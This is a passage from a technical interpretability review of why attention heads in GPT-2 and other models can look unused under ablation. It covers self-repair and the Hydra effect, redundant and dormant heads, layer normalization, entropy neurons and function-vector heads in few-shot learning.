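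Copy-suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. If L10H7 lowers a token's logit, L11H10 has less left to suppress, so removing L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more. McDougall and colleagues found that about half of L10H7's effect on the loss through later components went through L11H10.

On repeated random tokens, losing an induction head should reduce copy suppression in the same way. But the reduced suppression can hide only part of the loss in GPT-2 small, because removing the model's top five heads destroyed most of its ability to copy.

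### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) also found self-repair in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of later layers changed.

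Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. The paper named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Later MLPs also compensated. In the intact model they often lowered the logit of the most likely token, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted it was ablated.

In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The paper also reports that, for layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost direct effect predicts 92% of the variation in later layers' responses. This figure measures how predictable the responses were, not how much of the logit they restored. The repair was incomplete in every layer after the 13th.

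In earlier layers, other attention layers did much of the compensating, but at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs. So strong self-repair doesn't imply that a backup head exists.

These experiments removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single heads, on ordinary text, in several families of models including GPT-2 small and medium. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. For many heads in later layers, the components after the head partly compensated for its loss, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, these components overcorrected and the correct token's logit went up.

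### Repair by layer normalization and neurons

Some self-repair involves no other head or neuron, only the change in the final layer normalization's scale mentioned earlier. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so layer normalization divides it by a smaller number and every remaining contribution counts for more. If the divisor is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, and no later head or MLP reacts, then

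$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 1 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 1 = −0.72, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than a quarter of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This estimate is rough because some tokens gave such extreme values that the researchers had to cap every token's value between 0% and 100% before averaging.

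How much the scale changes depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, resampling the output shortened the stream on 91% of the tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. Using the average output did so on 99% of these tokens, and zeroing it did so on all of them. In GPT-2 small, zeroing L11H3 also changed the scale more than the other replacements did. Layer normalization scales a shorter stream up more, so ablating a head can strengthen everything else in the stream. The versions of GPT-2 without layer normalization, described earlier, would not have this problem.

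Individual neurons also contribute to self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons often account for much of it. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect, although the last layer has 11,008 neurons.

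The neurons responsible for self-repair differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest. It would therefore be difficult to prevent this kind of repair by removing a fixed set of neurons.

### Are induction heads repaired?

Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired. If so, the small effect of removing the top five heads in GPT-2 medium and large is probably due more to saturation, or to other heads that were already copying, than to self-repair. The nested removals described earlier fit this explanation, since the top five heads in GPT-2 medium mattered more once other heads were gone. But an anecdotal remark is weak evidence, and they measured only direct effects on the logits.

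The researchers suggest that what they call the iterative inference hypothesis could explain the difference. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads can then perform the same task, and the earliest one to do so leaves less error for the others to correct. One head in GPT-2 medium, L21H1, behaves roughly like this. When the researchers added three times its output back into its input, its direct effect fell, as would be expected if the head does less when its task is already done. Induction may be too basic for this arrangement, because the model needs it in almost every prompt.

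Later layers can also cancel earlier ones in a model with no ablations. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The correction was larger when the previous layer contributed more, so weakening a layer should also weaken the correction.

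GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so results from newer models may overstate how much its layers offset one another. Some of GPT-2's heads are still self-repaired, so the pattern can't be necessary for self-repair. However, the measurement averages over whole layers and could easily miss a single head that cancels another, as L10H7 does.

### Does dropout cause backup behaviour?

Dropout sets some of a network's internal values to zero at random during training, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, and *Interpretability in the Wild* suggests that this is why the model has backup heads. The idea is appealing because heads aren't ablated in normal use, so backups would otherwise seem to waste parameters.

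But dropout can't be the whole explanation. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still showed the Hydra effect. Singh and colleagues also trained their model without dropout, and it still formed redundant induction heads. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in models trained without dropout, so the repair that comes from losing copy suppression doesn't require dropout either.

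Evidence from GPT-Neo, a model about the size of GPT-2 small that apparently had no dropout in training, concerns induction more directly. In an informal test with ten random tokens followed by a copy of them, four heads in layer 6 had the induction pattern. Ablating L6H1 raised the loss, while ablating L6H0, L6H6 or L6H11 lowered it. But once L6H1 was ablated, ablating the other three raised the loss, so they seemed to help only when L6H1 was missing.

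All four heads are in the same layer, so removing L6H1 could not have changed the vectors the other three wrote. Either later components used those vectors differently, or the vectors affected the loss differently because the other logits had changed. This is evidence of redundancy without dropout, but not of backup heads that switch on.

Dropout might still make backup behaviour stronger. In the informal work on GPT-Neo, compensation seemed weaker than in GPT-2 small, but the two models also differ in other ways, including training data. Training two copies of GPT-2 that differ only in dropout would be a much better test.

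Patrawala and colleagues tentatively link dropout to the absence of corrections between layers, because GPT-2 and Phi-3 both apply dropout after their attention and MLP blocks. This would make sense if a correction is harmful when dropout has already removed what it was meant to correct. Dropout might therefore encourage spare heads but discourage heads that cancel others.

McGrath and colleagues also conjecture that weight updates may occasionally break a component during training, which would favour models that can compensate for the damage, even without dropout.

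### Telling the cases apart

A head can look unused in several situations. In the hypothetical cases below, a researcher is testing head A, the model also has a head B, and the rest of the model always adds 8 to the correct token's logit. All rival logits are 0, and the numbers ignore layer normalization. The backup and cancellation rows follow toy models by McGrath and colleagues.

| Case | Rise in loss without A | Fall in logit without A | Fall in logit with later components frozen | Fall in logit if B is already gone |
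|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation: A and B each add 8 | 0.006 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Backup: A adds 8, and B adds 8 only without A | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Cancellation: A and B each add 8, and a later component cancels A | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Idle: A adds 0 and B adds 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss barely differs between these cases, but the other three tests together distinguish all four. Results for real heads will be less clear, because one head can be partly backed up, partly cancelled and partly saturated at once.

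Ablating the head while freezing later components at their values from the intact run isolates the head's direct effect. Comparing this with the total effect from an ordinary ablation shows how much the later components reacted. One can also freeze only the heads, only the MLPs or only the layer normalization to see where a repair comes from. These tests would show whether self-repair explains any of the small effect of the top five heads in GPT-2 medium.

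However, freezing doesn't distinguish a useful contribution from one that the model always cancels. Like direct logit attribution, it also misses what previous-token heads contribute. It doesn't correct for saturation either, so the loss may still barely change.

Joint ablation removes several heads together. If $E$ is the effect of a removal, one can compare the joint effect with the separate ones:

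$$\text{interaction} = E(A, B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

For two of the three heads in the first example, the interaction is 2.87 nats in the loss but 0 in the logit. A large interaction in the loss therefore does not prove that one head reacts to the removal of another. Joint ablation also shows only that the group matters. An idle head in an important group will appear to contribute, and ablating a large enough group will damage the model whatever its members do.

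Conditional ablation measures the effect of ablating one head after its likely substitutes have been ablated. For a head $A$ with substitutes $B$, this effect is $E(A, B) - E(B)$. The GPT-Neo test used this method and revealed a contribution that single ablations had not detected.

The main difficulty is choosing which substitutes to remove. If the researcher misses one, the head will still look unused, and a list based on induction scores will leave out neurons and heads with other attention patterns. The opposite mistake is to remove something the head depends on. Without the previous-token heads, even a working induction head could not find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The test also becomes insensitive once the model predicts so badly that removing the head can barely make it worse.

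Keeping only one of the candidate heads avoids the need to guess which of the others is its substitute. In the saturation example, one head on its own lowers the loss by 7.94 nats, while removing it from the intact model raises the loss by only 0.006. In GPT-2, the test would remove all but one of the high-scoring heads and leave the previous-token heads in place. The test can miss a head that works only in combination with another. It can also make a head look more important than it normally is, because removing the others may activate a backup that does nothing in the intact model.

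### Too many combinations

GPT-2 small has too many possible sets of heads for researchers to test them all. Its 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, which is a manageable number, and 487,344 sets of three. The 30 heads in the community that Wang removed have about 1.07 billion subsets, and all 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

Testing only a sample of subsets instead can give false reassurance. *Interpretability in the Wild* proposes a circuit of 26 heads for choosing the right name. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave them performing about equally well. The researchers first tried removing random subsets and whole groups of similar heads, and the circuit's performance stayed close to the full model's.

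They then searched for bad cases by adding heads to the removed set one at a time, each time choosing the head that widened the gap most. They found subsets with gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These subsets usually mixed heads with different functions, so people would have been unlikely to pick them by hand.

A step-by-step search can also fail. If three heads can each perform the whole task, removing any one or two of them changes nothing, so the search has no basis for selecting them. It is more likely to succeed if it uses logits or starts from heads with large direct effects.

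### Does a spare head count as used?

If "used" means that the output would change without the head, then a perfectly redundant head is unused. This definition is useful for some purposes, such as making a model smaller, because the head can be deleted without changing the output on the inputs tested.

But the same reasoning applies to every head in a redundant group. In the saturation example, each of the three heads looks unnecessary when the other two are present, yet removing all three destroys the prediction. It would be strange to say the model uses none of them. *Interpretability in the Wild* considers a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer, and holds that a complete explanation should include both because the model computes with both. Singh and colleagues similarly warn that researchers who rely only on removals can dismiss parts that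 implement the function.

This argument is convincing for a head that already contributes, but weaker for a backup head that writes nothing useful until another head is removed. On those inputs, the intact model doesn't use the backup's capability, and an explanation of an ordinary prediction doesn't need to include it.

McGrath and colleagues ask which layer is responsible for an effect when one layer produces it and another would have done so otherwise. They suggest looking to the theory of actual causality, which deals with cases where one cause pre-empts another. Roughly, the theory involves holding some other facts as they actually were while asking what would have happened without the supposed cause. If the backup is held at its normal, inactive output, the effect depends on the original head, which therefore counts as the cause. This is very close to freezing later components. It doesn't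 settle the saturation case, where every head is active and any two are enough. That case also requires considering what would happen if some of the other heads were absent, as conditional ablation does.

It therefore seems best to call a head redundant if it contributes in the intact model but other heads could compensate for its loss, and a spare if it contributes only when other heads are missing. Both labels apply only to the inputs tested. For example, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small are spares in one kind of sentence, but Rushing and Nanda found that they also move names in more general text, even with the main name movers intact.

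## Heads that are used on other text or through later components

A head can look unused even when no other head could replace it. The test text may not contain anything the head responds to, or the head's output may affect the prediction through a path that the test doesn't measure. Both cases occur among the high-scoring heads in GPT-2 small.

### Long and short matches

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* that L5H1 and L5H5 respond to different kinds of repetition. L5H5 needs only the current token to match an earlier one, while L5H1 mostly needs a match of two or more tokens in a row. The two heads look redundant because they are in the same layer and both score highly on repeated random blocks.

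A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few "features" from a long list. Many features have a meaning that people can recognise, such as "the current text is about pets". Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small, on the joined outputs of the layer's 12 heads. Each feature $i$ is therefore a vector $d_i$ with 12 slices, one per head, and head $k$'s share of the feature is

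$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each head, they read the ten features in which it had the largest share. L5H1's features responded when "A B" came up again after an earlier "A B C". This gave them the idea that L5H1 specialises in long matches, and they tested it in three ways that didn't involve autoencoders:

- On random tokens with matches of different lengths, L5H1's induction score rose from less than 0.3 for one matching token to more than 0.7 for longer matches. L5H5 already scored 0.7 on short ones.
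- They found long matches in ordinary text and replaced one token in each, so that only the current token still matched. L5H1's average attention to the induction target fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43.
- L5H1's direct contribution to the right token's logit rose sharply with the length of the match. L5H5's stayed about the same.

The standard induction score can't show this difference. When a block of 128 random tokens repeats, the match grows by one token at each step, so 126 of the 127 positions in the score have a match of at least two tokens. L5H1 therefore gets the long match it needs at almost every position, but it would probably look idle on text where only single words recur.

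Induction heads don't always divide the work like this. In the two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied, both induction heads used long matches.

### Heads with several roles

Kissane and colleagues also examined the top ten features of each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. A head's ten features were closely related in only 14 cases, so the researchers estimate that at least 90% of the heads perform two or more tasks.

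The features of one of these heads, L10H2, suggested two unrelated jobs: repeating a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completing the random-looking part of a web address. To check this, they wrote a set of prompts for each job and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing L10H2 raised the loss most on both sets. Testing on only one set would have missed the other job.

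The 90% figure is rough because it depends on one annotator's judgement of which features belong together. For example, all ten features of L5H10 track the general context, but the annotator counted them as separate roles because some of the contexts were unrelated. On a looser reading, L5H10 has one role. Looking at only ten features can instead undercount roles, because a head that seems to have one role may have others further down the list.

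The estimate is also weak evidence about any particular high-scoring head. L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10 are among the few heads whose ten most prominent features all fell into one group. That group was induction for all three, though of a non-standard kind in L7H2. But L6H9 is also used to choose between names, as described below, so a head's ten most prominent features can leave out something important.

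### Narrow tests in a newer model

Researchers at Anthropic have found similar problems in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much newer model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing what a head attends to across a broad range of text. The researchers used it on heads that earlier studies had described using a single task, and found that those descriptions rarely matched the heads' behaviour across that range.

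One of these heads helps the model keep track of line width by attending from each line break to the previous one. It also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the model reads as two tokens, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for these three behaviours, which suggests that the behaviours are distinct. Surprisingly, the head attended strongly to the "1" only in years from 1000 to 1986.

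A narrow test can also make a head look more specialised than it is. An earlier study described another head as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to pick out, more generally, whatever the text is about to mention again.

A third head behaved very consistently on sentences written to test it. Each of 185 sentences listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was foreign. The country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four 98% of the time. But many of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text don't clearly fit this pattern, and some aren't about places.

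These case studies rely on attention patterns and on estimates of which features cause them, without ablating the heads. They are a good way to find other functions a head might have, but they don't show how much the model's output depends on those functions.

### Matching meanings and whole words

Luger and colleagues also found that early induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 often copy literally, while those in the middle layers can match on meaning or sound. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query encodes an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key encodes a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would. Other heads match opposites, words across languages, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

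The induction score misses these matches because it counts attention only where the tokens are identical. Luger and colleagues calculate their score on ordinary text, and it still doesn't track fuzzy induction.

A token-level test can also miss the concept induction heads in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. The researchers looked for these heads with words such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains some random tokens, then "waxwing", then the same random tokens followed by "w". The researchers took a head's output at the position just before the second "w" and inserted it into a prompt whose first half was unrelated. If this made "ax" more likely after "w", the head was probably carrying information about more than the next token.

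Ablating the concept induction heads in Llama-2-7b made the model worse at translating words and giving synonyms or antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. With the token induction heads ablated instead, it failed to copy nonsense but could still do the other tasks. When the researchers ablated 32 token induction heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model paraphrased it.

The model could still copy ordinary English words when either kind of head was removed, because the other kind was enough. Testing only that task would have made both kinds look unused. The results were similar in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 and less clear in Pythia-6.9b. The study didn't include GPT-2, so it is an open question whether any of GPT-2's heads specialise in this way.

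### Choosing between earlier occurrences

A repeated random block also doesn't test how a head attends when the same word has appeared earlier with several different successors, as often happens in ordinary text. Each token in the block usually has only one earlier occurrence, so there is one obvious place to attend.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, describe a text that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco and ends with "San" where the context calls for "Antonio". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, head L2H3 attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", while L19H3 attended more to "Antonio". On artificial sequences where the right successor depended on the order of the preceding tokens, some induction heads in later layers learned to pick it out, but those in earlier layers did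 not.

Zeroing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller Qwen2.5 models to chance accuracy on these sequences, while zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good evidence that the induction heads matter as a group. But Saanum and colleagues zeroed the selective and unselective heads together, so the result doesn't show what each kind contributes.

The selectivity seems to depend on the output of earlier heads. L13H4 in Qwen2.5-1.5B looks like a previous-token head. When Saanum and colleagues ablated it, the induction head L14H3 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it hardly favored the ones that fitted the context.

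Heads can also differ in which copy they attend to, even when the copies are identical. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) repeated a phrase from Shakespeare seven times and examined heads in layer 15 of the same model. One attended mostly to the latest copy, one to the first, and one to all of them about equally. When the researchers scrambled the third copy, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it.

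These heads would be very hard to tell apart on text with only one earlier copy of a block. So two heads that seem redundant on a block and its repeat may do different things on text with more repeats.

### Dormant heads

High-scoring induction heads in GPT-2 seem to attend to the first token when nothing in the text matches, as idle heads often did in the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied. In *Attention sink*, Adewuyi ran GPT-2 on a 128-token sample of ordinary text, and all the heads with an induction score of at least 0.4 put most of their attention on the first token. This is a very small test, but *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* also reports that induction heads in a small model often attend to the first token if the current one hasn't appeared before.

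Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a head dormant on a token if it adds very little to the residual stream there, and active if it adds a lot. Attending to the first token makes a head dormant because the vector it picks up from that token, $W_{OV}x_1$, is unusually small. They list GPT-2 among the models that show this pattern.

In one study of dormancy, researchers trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head on strings of characters. After a "t", an "e" or a space, the correct next character was a copy of the character before it. After any other character, the correct prediction depended only on that character, so the MLP could handle it alone. The head learned to attend to the preceding character when it had to be copied, and to the start-of-sequence token otherwise.

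Zeroing the head made the model worse than random guessing at the copying task but had no effect on the other task. So the measured effect of ablating a head can depend heavily on which characters one counts.

Guo and colleagues also explain how training produces this behaviour. Suppose the model already predicts well at some token, and anything the head copied from the text would make the prediction worse. Training then shifts the head's attention towards the first token. Because the head now attends there so much, any vector it picks up from that token also affects the prediction, so training shrinks the vector. Attending to the first token then disturbs the prediction even less, which favours attending there. They proved that, in a simplified version of the model with this vector held fixed, the attention score for the first token grows like $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln t$, where $t$ is training time.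 When they replaced the softmax with a function that lets a head attend to nothing, the pattern didn't form.

In the larger model Llama 2-7B, head L16H25 is active on computer code from GitHub but dormant on Wikipedia, so ablating it only on Wikipedia text would make it look unused.

A large share of attention on the first token doesn't prove that a head is dormant, however. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* deals with this by weighting each share by the length of the vector that the head would read:

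$$\tilde A_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j \rVert}{\sum_{m \le i} A_{im}\,\lVert v_m \rVert}$$

Here $v_j$ is the vector that the head reads at position $j$. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token, where $v_j$ has length 0.1, and 0.1 on another token, where $v_j$ has length 1. The weighted shares are 0.47 and 0.53, so the token that gets little attention supplies slightly more of the output.

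### What ablation on ordinary text measures

If a head is active on a fraction $q$ of tokens, the average effect of ablating it is

$$\Delta L = q\,\Delta L_{\text{active}} + (1-q)\,\Delta L_{\text{dormant}}$$

When $q$ is small, even a large effect on the active tokens almost disappears from the average. This would help explain why removing the top five heads in GPT-2 small barely raised the loss on natural text but badly damaged copying of a random block, where the heads have a match at every position.

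A small average effect on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that an induction head is unused. Reporting the effect on active tokens separately, along with how common those tokens are, is more informative. One can identify them by the weighted attention shares or by checking where the text repeats. Picking the tokens where ablation does the most damage would be circular, because ablating almost any head will seem to do damage on some tokens by chance.

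Dormancy also affects what to replace a head's output with. Suppose a head writes the same vector, of length 10, on 10% of tokens and almost nothing on the rest, so its average output has a length of about 1. Mean ablation inserts this average at the 90% of positions where the head normally writes almost nothing, which could itself do some damage. Zero ablation barely changes those positions. The problem could be worse if the average is taken over repeated blocks, where the head is active much more often than in ordinary text.

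Another option, which suits induction heads well, is to force the head to attend only to the first token. The head then writes what it normally writes when it has no match, so later components receive the kind of input they usually get from it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) used this method to show that induction heads in GPT-2 small influence the model's confidence, as discussed below.

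### The indirect-object task

Even on the right text, a head's main effect may come through later components. The clearest case in GPT-2 small is the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with " Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* traces how L5H5 and L6H9 contribute to the answer:

1. At the second "John", these two heads attend to "went", the word that followed the first "John". This is ordinary induction attention. Two duplicate-token heads, L0H1 and L3H0, attend to the first "John" itself.
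2. At the final "to", four heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) attend to the second "John" and pick up what the earlier heads wrote there. The paper calls them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.
3. The S-inhibition heads' output enters the queries of the name movers and steers their attention away from "John".
4. The name movers attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of that name.

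An induction head would normally raise the logit of "went" here, which doesn't help predict the final word. Also, L5H5 and L6H9 write this information at "John", while the prediction comes from the residual stream at "to". What they write at "John" therefore has exactly zero direct effect on the answer, so direct logit attribution at the last word can't detect it, however important it is.

The researchers found this route by path patching backwards from the answer, then tested what information travelled along it. They replaced the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with output from other sentences, and compared the resulting fall in the logit difference between the names with the fall from altering the S-inhibition heads themselves. The fall was at least 88% as large when the other sentences gave a misleading signal about position, but less than 8% as large when they had a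 different repeated name in the same positions. So the heads mainly pass on where the first "John" was, with little information about the name itself.

The 88% figure covers the duplicate-token heads as well as the induction heads, so it doesn't measure how much GPT-2 depends on L5H5 or L6H9 alone. The researchers also didn't work out how the induction heads produce the position signal.

Results from changing the wording support the general account. If an extra sentence mentions Mary again, both names are duplicates and the signal no longer picks out one of them. With this change, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra mention of John caused no such increase.

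### What the position signal contains

Kissane and colleagues later found that "position" here means position relative to the word "and". They removed the features of attention layer 5 one at a time and found three whose removal noticeably reduced the logit difference. All three responded to repeated tokens whose earlier occurrence came just before or just after "and".

To check this, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from a very different prompt, which had other names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions of the repeated name. They kept only whether that name first came before or after "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zeroing these outputs is 0% and leaving them alone is 100%. Changing only "and" to "alongside" left it with about 43%. Five other replacements left between 29%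 and 68%.

Induction attention would be a simple way to get this information. The word after "John" is "went" in "Mary and John went" but "and" in "John and Mary went", so a head that attends to the word after the first "John" can distinguish the two orders. This is only a plausible explanation, because the experiment replaced the output of whole attention layers, so other heads in layers 5 and 6 could also have contributed.

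The case is still strong evidence against judging a head by the token it promotes. L5H5 and L6H9 contribute here through the same attention pattern that gave them a high induction score, but the model uses their output to find a name elsewhere in the sentence.

### Induction heads and confidence

Induction heads can also affect the confidence of a prediction without changing which token is most likely. Stolfo and colleagues trace this effect to entropy neurons, a small group of neurons in the last MLP. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are, and is 0 when one token has all the probability.

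An entropy neuron writes a vector $v$ that the unembedding $W_U$ almost ignores, so $W_U v \approx 0$. But the vector still makes the residual stream longer, and the final layer normalization divides the stream by a larger number $\sigma$:

$$\text{logits} = \frac{W_U(x+v)}{\sigma(x+v)} \approx \frac{W_U x}{\sigma(x+v)}$$

All the logits shrink by the same factor, so their order stays the same while the probabilities become more even. For example, suppose only two tokens are plausible and their logits differ by 4, which gives the more likely one a probability of 0.982. If $\sigma$ rises by 25%, the difference falls to 3.2 and the probability falls to 0.961.

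This is possible in GPT-2 small because its unembedding maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions to nearly zero. The six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues selected write almost entirely to these dimensions. Direct logit attribution misses most of their effect because it keeps $\sigma$ fixed.

To see what the neurons do during induction, the researchers repeated a 100-token passage of web text. They then kept neuron 2378 in layer 11 from rising above its average activation on the first copy. This reduced the entropy of the model's predictions on the second copy by up to 70%, so the neuron normally makes the model much less certain while text is repeating.

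This seems to be hedging. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but prevents a very large loss when the model is confident and wrong. Repetition creates a risk of confident errors because a repeated phrase can end differently the second time.

They then forced the three highest-scoring heads in their ranking to attend to the first token. Forcing L5H1 alone clearly lowered the neuron's activation. Forcing L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but forcing all three together brought the activation close to its level on the first copy. Someone testing one head at a time would have concluded that L5H5 and L6H9 didn't matter here, and the same mistake is possible when measuring a head's effect on the prediction itself.

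It is less certain what the neuron responds to. It could simply respond to the model's confidence in its prediction, which falls when the induction heads stop working. Stolfo and colleagues have preliminary evidence for a more specific explanation, in which induction heads write a separate signal that text is repeating.

In both cases, an induction head on an exact repeat raises the logit of the right token but also activates a neuron that shrinks all the logits, which partly offsets the first effect. Removing the head removes both effects, so the loss may rise by less than you would expect from its direct effect alone. Stolfo and colleagues measured the neuron's activation after altering the heads but didn't measure how much this changed the loss, so the size of the offset is unknown.

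An exact repeat also shows only how hedging hurts predictions. Seeing where it helps would require prompts in which the text repeats for a while and then departs from the original. A head that looks slightly harmful on exact repeats could turn out to be useful on those prompts.

### Heads that use distant context but score low

Conversely, some heads depend on earlier text without having a high induction score. The evidence is a comment by Variengien under *Some common confusion about induction heads*. A reader had asked whether some induction-like heads might not respond to random tokens because these are so unlike ordinary text. Variengien had no confident answer but pointed to the experiment on distant context described earlier, which came from REMIX, a research programme at Redwood Research.

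That experiment starts from an effect on the output and requires no assumption about where a head should attend, so it can find heads that the induction score would miss.

The comment doesn't name the heads. They may do fuzzy induction or track the general topic, as L5H10 seems to. A head could also be sensitive to distant text while attending only to nearby tokens, because earlier heads may have already moved information from the distant text to those tokens. The S-inhibition heads work somewhat like this, since they get information about the first "John" by attending to the second.

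Such heads also complicate the choice of controls. If a random set of heads from the same layers includes several of them, removing that set could hurt the model on ordinary text as much as removing the high-scoring heads. The high-scoring heads would then look no more important than average, even if the model relies on both groups.

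## Induction heads, few-shot learning and by-products of training

The most ambitious role that researchers have proposed for induction heads is few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a handful of examples in the prompt. For example, it might continue "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with " Cairo". If GPT-2's high-scoring heads are responsible for this ability, tests on repeated random tokens would miss much of their value. If they aren't, some of them may be left over from an earlier stage of training.

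Early evidence suggested a link between induction heads and few-shot learning. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, removing up to about 70% of OPT-66B's heads hardly changed accuracy across 14 language tasks. The heads that mattered most for these tasks partly overlapped with those that scored well on prefix matching and copying. This overlap is weak evidence, because a head can have an induction pattern but help with the tasks in some other way.

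### Finding function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt tested a rival explanation, that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose output carries a summary of the task. They find these heads by the patching test described earlier. If $\bar h_t$ is a head's average output for task $t$, and $\tilde x$ is a prompt with shuffled answers, the test measures how much inserting $\bar h_t$ raises the probability of the right answer $y$:

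$$S_{FV} = p(y \mid \tilde x;\ h := \bar h_t) - p(y \mid \tilde x)$$

The function-vector score is the average rise over many tasks and prompts. Because this is a denoising test, finding out whether the model depends on the head still requires ablation.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. In each model, they counted the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. No head was in both groups in seven of the models, and the overlap was 5–15% in the other five. GPT-2 small must be one of the models with no overlap, because its top 2% is at most three heads, so one shared head would be an overlap of at least a third.

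But the two scores are correlated. In most of the models, the function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function-vector score, so removing a large set of induction heads will probably remove some function-vector heads too.

### Removing one kind and keeping the other

Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of the top 1–20% of heads with averages and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, separate from the 26 they had used to find the function-vector heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads in all 12 models, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads.

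They then repeated the test without the heads that scored highly on both measures. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any that were also in the top 2% for function-vector score, and they did the reverse when removing function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy a lot. Most of the earlier effect of removing induction heads therefore seems to have come from the heads that overlap.

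Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of function-vector heads with induction heads is a little uneven. They chose function-vector heads for their effect on few-shot answers, but chose induction heads for where they attend on random tokens. Heads chosen for their effect on some tasks should matter more on similar tasks. This doesn't weaken the comparison between induction heads and random heads, which matters more here. But that comparison leaves the main function-vector heads in place, so it could miss a contribution from induction heads that the function-vector heads can replace.

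### What this means for GPT-2

Yin and Steinhardt show their GPT-2 results in graphs without stating individual accuracies, but several of their general findings cover these models. Function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy in all four GPT-2 sizes, though the two kinds had similar effects in Pythia-70M, the smallest model they tested. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, induction heads mattered no more than random heads. GPT-2 XL is the only GPT-2 model that large, so this finding may not hold for small, medium or large.

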